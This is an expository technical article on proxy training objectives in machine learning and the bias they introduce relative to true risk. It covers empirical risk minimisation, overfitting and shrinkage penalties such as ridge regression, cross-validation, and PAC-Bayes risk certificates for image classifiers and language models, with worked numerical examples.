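# Proxy training objectives and the bias they introduce relative to the true risk

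## What training minimises and what it is meant to minimise

In machine learning, a proxy training objective is a quantity that a learning algorithm minimises in place of the quantity its users care about. Nearly every application has one. A hospital wants predictions that hold for next year's patients, but it can only fit a model to patients it has already treated. A company wants a chatbot that gives good answers, but its engineers begin by training it to predict the next word of existing text. Training on a proxy may not produce the model that would do best at the real task, and the resulting loss of performance is the proxy's bias. Researchers can calculate or bound this bias for many proxies. For some it is zero, and a few proxies produce better models than a more direct objective would from the same data.

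### Loss, model class and risk

A loss function measures, as a number, how bad a prediction is once the outcome is known. Squared error is the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, and absolute error is the size of that difference. The model class is the set of models that training can return, such as all straight lines or all settings of the weights in one neural network.

The expected risk of a model f, also called its true risk, is its average loss over the whole population of cases it will meet. If x is an input, y the outcome and ℓ the loss, then

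R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where E stands for the average over the population. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The goal is to minimise the true risk R, but R depends on an unknown probability distribution, and the only information about that distribution is in the training set (Vapnik, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*). The usual response is to minimise the empirical risk R̂ instead, a principle called empirical risk minimisation. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

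The population is unknown in every learning problem, and some problems have further obstacles. A loss can be hard to optimise even on available data. The number of mistakes a classifier makes, for example, changes in jumps and gives an algorithm no slope to follow, so engineers replace it with a smoother loss. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, add that labels can be expensive, that privacy law can make data unavailable, and that evaluating the objective once may require a physical robot to carry out a task slowly and at some risk of damage. Sometimes nobody recorded the outcome that matters. For example, a health system that wants to find its sickest patients may have good records only of how much each patient's care cost.

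Excess risk is a model's true risk minus the lowest attainable true risk. That lowest risk can be defined over the model class or over all possible models. The lowest risk over all possible models is called the Bayes risk, and it can be much lower than the lowest risk in the class.

### Objective bias

With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, training would return the model g that minimises the proxy, while the model b in the same class has the lowest true risk R. The objective bias is the difference R(g) − R(b). It depends on the proxy only through where the proxy has its minimum, so adding 5 to the proxy everywhere leaves the objective bias unchanged, even if it makes the proxy a worse estimate of the risk. Empirical risk has no objective bias when the training examples are a random sample from the population, because with enough data it converges to the true risk.

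A small example shows a bias that is not zero. An outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, there are no inputs, and a model is a single number a between 0 and 10. Absolute error is the loss that matters. Its expected value is

0.6a + 0.4(10 − a) = 4 + 0.2a,

so the best prediction is 0, with a risk of 4.0. Suppose that training minimises squared error instead. The expected squared error is a² − 8a + 40, which is lowest at the mean, a = 4. The absolute risk there is 4.8, and the objective bias is 0.8.

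More data does not reduce the expected risk when the training objective is squared error. The prediction that minimises squared error on a sample is the sample average, and because the absolute risk rises linearly with a, the expected risk of that prediction is 4.8 at every sample size. Minimising absolute error instead gives the sample median, whose expected risk falls as the sample grows.

| Training examples | Expected absolute risk, squared error as proxy | Expected absolute risk, absolute error minimised directly |
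|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 11 | 4.80 | 4.49 |
| 101 | 4.80 | 4.04 |

The difference between mean and median matters in forecasting. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared several forecasters. One knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true mean each day. Its average absolute error was 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a forecaster who answered 0.05 every day. A forecaster who also knew the process but gave the median scored 0.86, the best attainable score. Using the mean raised the error by 0.11, or about an eighth, even though neither forecaster had to estimate anything. If the distribution had been symmetric, the mean and median would have coincided and the two forecasts would have scored the same.

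### The other sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess risk of a trained model into approximation, estimation and optimisation error. They assume that the training loss is the loss that matters. When the training loss is a proxy, objective bias is a fourth term.

| Source | The two models it compares | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Best model in the class and best model of any kind | None; a larger class reduces it |
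| Objective bias | Proxy's minimiser with unlimited data and best model in the class | None |
| Estimation error | Proxy's minimiser on the training set and its minimiser with unlimited data | Shrinks |
| Optimisation error | Model that training returned and proxy's minimiser on the training set | No fixed direction; more computation usually reduces it |

The four differences in true risk add up to the excess risk over the best model of any kind. When the proxy is the empirical risk, estimation error cannot be negative, because no model in the class has lower true risk than b. With a biased proxy, both estimation and optimisation error can be negative. In the example above, an optimiser that starts at 0 and stops at 3 minimises the proxy poorly but has a lower absolute risk (4.6) than one that reaches 4.

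The optimiser's row also needs qualifying when computing time is limited. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems limited by the number of examples from those limited by computing time. When time is the limit, optimising less accurately can give a lower true risk because it leaves time to process more examples. They compared four gradient methods and found that the stochastic ones, which use one random example per step, were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the best true risk for the time spent.

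The table omits overfitting bias because it is a measurement error. It is the amount by which a trained model's loss on its training data understates its true risk. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, distinguish it from statistical bias, a systematic error in the risk estimate that is present even for a model chosen without reference to the data. Statistical bias can shift the objective's minimum away from that of the true risk, in which case it causes objective bias. Overfitting bias arises even when the objective is an unbiased estimate of the risk of every fixed model, because training chooses the model to fit the particular examples.

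### A bound from the largest gap

One general guarantee needs very little. Let J(f) be the value of the proxy for model f, and suppose that J and R differ by at most d on every model in the class. Then the excess risk of the proxy's minimiser g, relative to the best model b, splits as

R(g) − R(b) = [R(g) − J(g)] + [J(g) − J(b)] + [J(b) − R(b)].

The first and last brackets are each at most d, and the middle one is at most zero because g minimises J. So the excess risk is at most 2d. The factor of 2 cannot be improved. Suppose two models have true risks of 0.3 and 0.5, and the proxy gives both a value of 0.4. Then d is 0.1, and choosing the worse model gives an excess risk of 0.2, which is 2d.

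The same argument underlies the standard theory of empirical risk minimisation, where J is the training loss and d is its largest deviation from the true risk over the class. A recent review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bounds the expected excess risk of a trained network by the sum of its approximation error, twice the expected largest deviation, and the amount by which the final training loss exceeds its minimum. Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence, in which the deviation becomes small over the whole class at once, is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to reach the best model in the class as data grows. For models with p parameters trained on n examples, Bottou and Bousquet give a deviation of order √(p/n) under boundedness conditions, so quadrupling the data halves the bound.

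These guarantees can be very loose. Vapnik gives a bound for classifiers in terms of the VC dimension h, the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − η, no classifier's error rate differs from its rate on the training set by more than

√{[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η]/n}.

For h = 20 and η = 0.05, this is 0.83 with 100 examples, which is nearly useless for an error rate, and 0.13 with 10,000.

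For a proxy that uses a different loss, the bound is often too loose to be useful for a simpler reason, which is that a good proxy need not be close to the risk in value. In the 0-or-10 example, the expected squared error at a = 10 is 60 and the absolute risk is 6, so d is 54 and the bound allows an excess risk of 108. Yet no prediction between 0 and 10 has an excess risk above 2. Rescaling the proxy helps, since multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which prediction minimises it. The best choice here is 0.025 times the squared error plus 3.8, which stays within 0.8 of the absolute risk everywhere and gives a bound of 1.6, still twice the true bias. In practice, the right scale can rarely be found, because finding it requires knowing the risk.

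A proxy with its minimum in the wrong place can still be useful if some information about the true objective is available. Besides that information, the method of Woodworth and colleagues requires only that the proxy have nearly the same curvature as the true objective. Suppose the true objective is w²/2, with its minimum at 0, and the proxy is (w − 3)²/2, with its minimum at 3. The slopes of the two functions differ by 3 at every point, so one measurement of the true slope is enough to find the difference, and adding 3 to the proxy's slope moves the minimum to 0. In realistic problems the measurements are noisy and the curvatures differ somewhat, so the method takes many small corrected steps.

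### Why a small average gap is not enough

The argument above does not hold if the largest gap is replaced with the average one, although the average is far easier to measure. Training selects the model with the lowest proxy value, and that model's gap may be much larger than average. Suppose a class contains 1,000 models, and the proxy is exactly right for 999 of them, whose true risks range from 0.2 to 0.6. The remaining model has a true risk of 0.6 and a proxy value of 0.1. The average gap is only 0.0005, but training returns this last model, and the excess risk is 0.4.

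*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the same thing happens to a model fitted to good data. A decision-maker chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1 to maximise an outcome. The true outcome peaks at some level t₀ and falls to zero at level 1. The fitted model is accurate on average, uses data from randomly assigned treatments, and passes evaluation on separate data, but its prediction is highest at level 1. With t₀ at 0.9, the model predicts 95 percent of the best attainable outcome at level 1, where the true outcome is zero. When the drop covers a narrow range of treatments, missing it adds little to the model's average error, but maximising the prediction still selects level 1.

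The failure comes from a change of distribution. Someone measures the gap on one mix of cases, and optimisation then produces another. To say how far the second lies from the first, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P gives outcome s the probability p(s) and Q gives it q(s), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)].

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Privacy Aware Learning*, give the general form, with an integral in place of the sum. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Then

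KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Swapping P and Q gives KL(Q‖P), which is about 0.37. The order matters most when one distribution rules something out. If Q gives probability zero to an outcome that P can produce, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while KL(Q‖P) may be modest.

The divergence is also an excess risk. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the coin is fair, a model that predicts Q has an expected loss of about 1.20, and the best possible model, which predicts P, has an expected loss of 0.69. The difference, 0.51, is KL(P‖Q).

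A small divergence limits how much an average can change when the distribution changes. By Pinsker's inequality, the averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 under P and Q differ by at most √(KL/2). So if the gap between proxy and truth on each case lies in that range and is small on average over the original cases, its average over the new cases cannot be much larger as long as the new distribution stays close to the original. For the two coins, the smaller divergence gives a bound of 0.43, and the true difference in the probability of heads is 0.4. In work on language models, the distributions are usually policies, which are models treated as probability distributions over responses to a prompt.

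### Overfitting bias and held-out data

In least squares, the classical method of fitting a linear model by minimising squared error, the overfitting bias has an exact formula. Take n examples, p parameters and outcomes that equal a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The noise has n independent components, and fitting p parameters absorbs p of them. What remains makes the expected training error

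σ²(1 − p/n).

Now draw fresh outcomes at the same inputs. The fitted model still carries the noise it absorbed, which is now pure error and comes on top of the new noise. The expected error is

σ²(1 + p/n).

With n = 100 examples, p = 20 parameters and σ² = 1, the training error is 0.8 and the error on fresh outcomes is 1.2. The true linear function would score 1.0 on both. Half of the overfitting bias of 0.4 therefore comes from the fitted model's lower error on the training data, and the other half from its higher error on fresh outcomes. Only the second half is excess risk. With 10,000 examples and the same 20 parameters, the training error is 0.998 and the error on fresh outcomes is 1.002.

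Statisticians call the gap optimism, a term that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces to Bradley Efron's 1986 work. For squared error at fixed inputs, it equals (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), twice the average covariance between each outcome and its fitted value. The more closely the model fits individual outcomes, the larger the gap. For least squares, the gap is 2σ²p/n, where σ² is the noise variance. Adding this amount to the training error corrects for the optimism and gives Mallows' Cp, which *Cross-validation* (2021) presents as a special case of the covariance approach. Computing Cp requires an estimate of σ².

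New cases rarely have the same inputs as the old ones, however. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, calculated that when the inputs follow a normal distribution and the linear model is correct, new inputs raise the expected error by a further (σ²p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1). In the example this is 0.053, which brings the error to 1.253 and the overfitting bias to about 0.45. They also proved that for least squares the error at new inputs is never lower on average than the error at the old ones. Methods that shrink the coefficients heavily can reverse this order.

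Outside least squares, there is seldom a formula for the gap between training loss and true risk, but its direction is certain for empirical risk minimisation on random samples. If b is a model with the lowest true risk in the class, the lowest training loss in the class is no higher than b's training loss, which on average equals b's true risk. The model that training selects has a true risk at least as high as b's, so on average the minimised training loss understates the selected model's true risk. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this optimistic bias from Jensen's inequality and connects it to the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis.

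The simplest remedy is to keep some examples out of training and average the model's loss on those. The model did not adapt to them, so the average is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new cases from the same population. The estimate is more precise with more held-out examples. For a classifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time, 1,000 of them give a standard error of about one percentage point. Holding out examples leaves fewer for training. Leave-one-out cross-validation reduces this problem by fitting n models, each on all but one of the n examples, and testing each model on the example it lacks. Rosset and Tibshirani call the result almost unbiased, since each model trains on n − 1 examples, but note that its variance can be high.

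When people use held-out data to choose among many models, the winner's score on that data tends to overstate its true performance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a loop that proposes several changes to a system, measures each one and keeps the best. The winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by (1 − h²)σκ, even on a fresh selection set. Here σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For ten candidates, κ is about 1.54. If the measured gains have a spread of 2 points and half their variance is noise, the winner's gain is overstated by about 1.5 points. Accepting only changes that appear to help can increase the overstatement. Suppose a single change does harm of size e and is measured with noise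 of standard deviation e. The measurement is unbiased over all trials, but it overstates the change's effect by about 1.53e on average in the trials where the change is accepted. A second held-out set that played no part in the choice gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's gain.

Held-out data can measure objective bias only if it is scored with the loss that matters. In the 0-or-10 example, the prediction 4 would have a held-out squared error near 24, the lowest any prediction can reach, so the bias would not show. Held-out absolute error would reveal it, because the prediction 4 has an expected absolute error of 4.8 and the lowest attainable is 4.0. If the outcome that matters was not recorded, the held-out examples lack it too, and no way of splitting the data will reveal the bias.

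## Adding a penalty to the training loss: shrinkage and PAC-Bayes bounds

One way to limit overfitting is to add a penalty to the training loss and minimise the sum. The penalty usually grows with the size of the model's coefficients or with the model's distance from some starting point. It introduces a bias by pulling the solution away from the best fit to the sample. When data are scarce, this bias can cause less error than fitting the noise would.

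### A penalty with an exact bias

Suppose that a population has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and that a statistician who does not know the mean estimates it from two observations. Their average is correct on average and has a variance of 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0.5. Multiplying it by a factor c moves the centre of the estimate from 1 to c and changes its variance to 0.5c². The expected squared error becomes

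(1 − c)² + 0.5c².

The sum is lowest at c = 2/3, where the first term is 0.111 and the second is 0.222. The total of 0.333 is a third less than the error of the unbiased estimate.

A penalty on the size of an estimate pulls it towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. If training minimises the average squared error on the sample plus λa², where a is the estimate and λ is the penalty weight, the solution is the sample average divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 2/3 of the sample average.

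Trading one term for the other is the bias-variance trade-off. Bias here means the distance between the truth and the average estimate over many possible samples, which coincides with objective bias only in the limit of unlimited data. If λ stays at 0.5 while the sample grows, the estimate converges to 2/3, and its excess risk under squared error converges to 0.111, which is the objective bias of the penalised loss. The unpenalised average converges to the truth. The two methods are equally accurate at five observations, and with more than five the fixed penalty makes the estimate less accurate.

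For a true mean θ and a sample average with variance v, the best factor is θ²/(θ² + v), which corresponds to λ = v/θ². The best penalty therefore depends on θ, which is what the statistician is trying to estimate. With a variance of 0.5 and a true mean of 3, the factor 2/3 would give an expected squared error of 1.22, more than twice that of the plain average. At this variance, the factor 2/3 lowers the error only if the true mean is within about 1.58 of zero.

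### Ridge regression

Ridge regression applies the same penalty to every coefficient of a linear model. It minimises

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ Σβⱼ².

The solution, as *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) gives it, is

β̂ = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹XᵀY/n,

where X holds the inputs, Y the outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is easier to read after rotating the axes so that the inputs are uncorrelated in the sample. Let sⱼ be the average squared input along axis j. Ridge regression then multiplies the least-squares coefficient on that axis by sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ), and the expected squared error of the coefficient is

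[λ/(sⱼ + λ)]²βⱼ² + (σ²/n)·sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)²,

where σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the squared bias, which rises with λ on every axis, as *Ridge Regularization* (2020) derives for fixed inputs. The second is the variance, which falls. Ridge regression shrinks most along axes on which the inputs hardly vary, and those are the axes on which least squares is least reliable.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best penalty of σ²/(nβⱼ²) on axis j, whatever the value of sⱼ. A single λ has to serve all the axes. For models with many parameters, *Ridge Regression* (2019) gives the optimum

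λ* = γσ²/α²,

where γ is the number of parameters per example and α² measures the total squared size of the coefficients. This is the rule for a single axis with the average squared coefficient in place of βⱼ². With a fixed number of parameters, the best penalty falls in proportion to 1/n. More data reduce the variance that the penalty is there to suppress, but they do not reduce the bias that a given λ causes.

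Suppose there are two axes with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.01, the true coefficient on each is 0.5, and σ² = 1. The best penalty is then 4/n. The table gives the expected excess risk, in thousandths, for predictions at the same inputs.

| Penalty weight λ | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.04 | 11.6 | 2.07 | 1.97 |
| 4/n | 11.6 | 0.196 | 0 |

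With 100 examples, the penalty reduces the excess risk of least squares by about two fifths. With 10,000 examples, the same penalty gives ten times the excess risk of least squares, and the best penalty improves on least squares by only 2 percent.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

Nobody knows σ² or the true coefficients in advance, and choosing λ by training loss would always give λ = 0. Analysts usually choose it by cross-validation instead. In the ten-fold version, they divide the examples into ten parts, fit the model to nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. They do this for each candidate λ, pick the one with the lowest average error, and refit the model on all the data. Because each fit uses only 90 percent of the examples and the best penalty is proportional to 1/n, the chosen λ tends to be about 11 percent too large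 for the full sample, and multiplying it by 0.9 corrects this.

Leave-one-out cross-validation for ridge regression needs only one fit instead of n. Provided the total penalty weight nλ stays the same, the prediction error on example i when the model is trained without it is (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the fitted value from the full dataset and hᵢ is the rate at which ŷᵢ changes with yᵢ.

The alternative is to correct the training error by adding Efron's covariance term, (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ). Its derivation is short. Let ỹᵢ be a fresh outcome at the same input as yᵢ. When (ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² and (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² are expanded, the squares have the same expectations in both and cancel. The remaining difference is

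2E[yᵢŷᵢ] − 2E[ỹᵢŷᵢ] = 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

because ỹᵢ is independent of the fit and has the same mean as yᵢ. Nothing in this argument depends on how the algorithm produced ŷᵢ, so it covers penalised fits too.

If the noise is normally distributed and the fit varies smoothly with the outcomes, the covariance in the formula is σ² times the expected derivative of ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ. Rosset and Tibshirani call this Stein's formula. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* credits Efron with defining the degrees of freedom of any fitting method from the same covariances. For ridge regression, the derivatives add up to Σ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ), which acts as an effective number of parameters. In the two-axis example with 100 examples and λ = 0.04, this number is 1.16 instead of 2, and the expected gap falls from 0.040 to 0.023.

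The formula gives the right shrinkage factor in the opening example. With two observations, the expected training error of c times the average is 2 − 3c + 1.5c², which is lowest at c = 1, meaning no shrinkage. The covariance correction, 2σ²c/n, equals c here. Adding it gives 2 − 2c + 1.5c², which is lowest at c = 2/3.

Cross-validation splits the sample, whereas the covariance approach uses all of it both for fitting and for estimating error, as *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) points out. Efron also extended his formula to other losses, but for these an unbiased estimate of the gap is hard to construct analytically, according to *Excess Optimism* (2016). *Assessing prediction error of nonparametric regression and classification under Bregman divergence* considers simulation and cross-validation as ways to estimate the gap, and shows that cross-validation amounts to estimating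 the covariance term.

Choosing the λ with the lowest estimated error biases that estimate downward. Let λ₀ be the fixed penalty with the lowest true error. *Excess Optimism* proves that if the estimate is unbiased for every fixed λ, then on average the chosen model's true error exceeds the error at λ₀ by at most the size of this bias. This holds because the lowest estimate is never above the estimate at λ₀, which is correct on average.

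### Penalties derived from a bound on the true risk

The ridge penalty has a convenient form, but its size has to be chosen using the data. Another approach is to take a theorem that gives an upper bound on the true risk and use that bound as the training objective. The theorem then determines the penalty, and the bound's value at the solution is a guarantee about new cases. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are the best-known bounds of this kind for neural networks.

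These bounds apply to randomised classifiers. Training returns a probability distribution Q over weights, called the posterior, and the classifier draws new weights from Q for each prediction. The prior P is another distribution over weights, which must be fixed without looking at the data used in the bound. Despite the names, Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule, and the guarantee holds even if P is an incorrect belief.

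Let R(Q) and R̂(Q) be the true and training error rates of the randomised classifier. Write kl(q‖p) for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state the PAC-Bayes-kl bound as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

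kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ K, where K = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

The proof begins with weights w fixed in advance. Their number of training errors follows a binomial distribution, and the average of exp[n·kl(R̂(w)‖R(w))] over possible training sets is at most 2√n. This bound still holds after averaging over weights drawn from P, because P does not depend on the data. Markov's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P for the actual training set is at most 2√n/δ.

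The next step moves from P to Q using the fact that, for any function φ of the weights, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Setting φ to n·kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)) bounds its average under Q by KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Since kl is convex, its value at the average error rates is at most its average value, and dividing by n gives the theorem. The inequality for φ holds for every Q at once, so an algorithm may use any method to choose Q after seeing the data.

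Consider 60,000 examples, a KL divergence of 600, a training error of 2 percent and 95 percent confidence. The logarithm is 9.19, so K = 609.19/60,000 = 0.01015. Pinsker's inequality turns the bound into

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(K/2) = 0.020 + 0.071,

a ceiling of 9.1 percent. Solving kl(0.02‖p) = 0.01015 numerically for the larger root gives p = 0.0468, a ceiling of 4.7 percent. The theorem and the data are the same in both cases. Pinsker's inequality simply discards much of the information when error rates are low.

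The exact ceiling has no simple formula, so training usually minimises a looser one. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues derived the objective

[√(R̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2)]²

from a refined form of Pinsker's inequality that is tighter when the true risk is below 25 percent. In the worked case it gives 5.3 percent. They also used an earlier bound with an adjustable number t between 0 and 2,

R̂(Q)/(1 − t/2) + K/[t(1 − t/2)],

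which gives the same 5.3 percent at the best t. For a fixed t, minimising this over Q amounts to minimising R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/(tn), a training loss plus a penalty. If P and Q are normal distributions centred at w₀ and w, with the same variance v in every direction, the KL divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2v). The result is a ridge penalty that shrinks the weights towards w₀ instead of zero, and its weight falls as 1/n, like that of the best ridge penalty. (The KL penalties common in the training of chatbots compare distributions over responses, and serve another purpose.)

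To make such an objective trainable, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replaced the error rate with cross-entropy, a smoother loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The theorem also requires a loss between 0 and 1, so they kept every probability above a small minimum, which caps the loss, and rescaled the result. After training, they computed the certificate, the final numerical upper bound, from the actual error rate and the exact kl inversion.

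### Certificates for image classifiers

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than a trivial ceiling, such as an error rate of 100 percent, and classical bounds for large neural networks usually are vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The networks had up to 2.4 million parameters and separated the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in the MNIST dataset, using 55,000 training images. Dziugaite and Roy first trained ordinary networks, then minimised the Pinsker form of the PAC-Bayes bound starting from the trained weights. They centred the prior on the random initial weights of the ordinary networks.

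Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bounds for six randomised networks ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 percent, but the networks' test errors were only 3.2 to 3.5 percent. Ordinary networks trained without the penalty had test errors of 1.3 to 1.8 percent. A conventional bound from held-out images would have been about 3 percent. As a check, Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels. It fitted them almost perfectly, and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

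Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues narrowed the gap, mainly by using a better prior. On the full ten-digit task, a convolutional network with a random prior had a certificate of 21.7 percent and a test error of 5.1 percent. When they trained the centre of the prior on half the examples and computed the certificate on the other half, the certificate fell to 1.55 percent. The test error fell to 1.04 percent, compared with 0.92 percent for an ordinary network.

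Much of this gain comes from ordinary training on half the data. The centre of the learned prior already had a test error of 1.04 percent, and minimising the bound hardly moved the posterior away from it. The certificate was therefore close to a held-out test of the prior. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes the same criticism of results on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, arguing that the approach is equivalent to a train-test split with added complexity. It also argues that the best PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from such a split.

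### Certificates for language models

For language models, researchers usually certify one model instead of a distribution. If Q puts all its probability on a model h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln[1/P(h)]. The prior can give each model a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of a compressed file from which a fixed program can rebuild the model. The divergence is then about 0.69L, so better compression lowers the upper bound on the model's true risk.

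Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied this idea to next-word prediction in the Pythia models. Earlier work had treated each document as one example. Because the models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, useful bounds required compressing them more than a hundredfold, which severely impaired them. Finzi and colleagues instead treated each token (a word or part of a word) as an example, which gave them about 20 examples per parameter. They also derived an inequality that allows successive tokens to depend on one another and gives a tighter bound when the loss varies little.

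In their typical case, with 3 bits per parameter, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm). Model size accounts for about 1.2 nats of this. Another 0.47 comes from mixing the model's predictions with random guesses, which keeps the loss finite, and about 0.1 comes from rounding the weights. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound on the true loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. The bound is loose, because in practice the gap between training and test loss is tiny when a model sees each text about once. It also covers only new next tokens in contexts that occurred in training, not new documents.

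Certificates for fine-tuned models can be much closer to measured performance, because only the change to the original model has to be compressed. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certified a 4-billion-parameter model trained on automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a "teacher" without tight limits on the size of the update, then trained a "student" with far fewer trainable parameters to imitate it, and rounded each of those parameters to one of five values. The certified minimum accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, and above the original model's accuracy in all four domains. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy.

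The theorem applies to the finished model regardless of how it was trained, so the certified quantity can differ from the training objective. For database queries, Zhu and colleagues trained with a reward of 1, 0 or −1 and certified the share of correct answers. Training the small update directly with rewards, instead of having it imitate the teacher, lowered the certified accuracy by 15 percent on average.

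*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes error bounds for judges, which are models that classify other language models' responses as safe or unsafe. The most compact updates for an 8-billion-parameter judge took about 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 training examples, the bounds for five judges were 16.9 to 22.6 percent, and the measured test errors were 16.2 to 21.3 percent. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to frozen weights, gave lower test errors of 14.0 to 14.6 percent, but its updates took 0.8 to 28 million bits and the bounds were vacuous. On the Egida benchmark, with 792 examples, even the compact updates had bounds of 36 percent or more, at least 15 percentage points above their test errors.

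The table compares error rates from selected experiments. The last column gives the error of a comparable model trained without the penalty or the severe compression.

| Experiment | Certificate | Test error of certified model | Test error after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy: two-class MNIST, 600 hidden units | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues: MNIST, random prior | 21.7% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
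| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues: MNIST, learned prior | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 15 layers, learned prior | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.1% |
| Lamb and colleagues: BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard 8B | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |
| Lamb and colleagues: Egida, Qwen3Guard 8B | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |

In every row, the certified model makes more errors than the ordinary one. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, offer a way to certify the ordinary model instead. They train a simpler model with a good certificate and measure how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs, which need no labels. The ordinary model can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or the two disagree. If the simpler model's error rate is at most 5 percent and the disagreement rate is at most 3 percent, the ordinary model's error rate is at most 8 percent. The method leaves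 the ordinary model unchanged, but the error bound it gives is never lower than the simpler model's, even if the ordinary model is more accurate.

### Loose bounds and wrong rankings

One objection to these bounds is that their values are a poor guide to a model's quality. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds were around five times the test error of the models trained to minimise them, so the models did well for reasons that the bound does not capture. Bounds can also rank models wrongly. Among the six networks, the one with three hidden layers had the lowest test error in both its ordinary and its randomised form but the second-worst certificate, though the differences between the randomised networks were small enough to be partly due to chance. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a much larger reversal for a fully connected network with a random prior. Minimising their refined bound gave a certificate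 of 31.6 percent and a test error of 9.2 percent. Adding only a tenth of KL(Q‖P)/n to the loss gave a certificate of 55.2 percent but a test error of 2.9 percent.

Looseness on its own is not a serious problem, since training depends on where the bound has its minimum and not on its height. The theorem also limits how bad the minimiser can be. Write pen(Q) for √(K/2), and let Q̂ minimise the Pinsker form of the bound. For any other distribution Q′,

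R(Q̂) ≤ R̂(Q̂) + pen(Q̂) ≤ R̂(Q′) + pen(Q′) ≤ R(Q′) + 2pen(Q′).

The first and last steps use the theorem, and the middle one holds because Q̂ minimises the bound. The result resembles the earlier guarantee of twice the largest gap between proxy and risk, but it depends only on the comparison model's penalty. Training can therefore search a class that contains badly overfitted models, because their penalties keep them from being selected just for having a low training error. The guarantee is still weak in practice, since 2pen is 14 percentage points in the worked case and the argument assumes that training minimises the error rate rather than cross-entropy.

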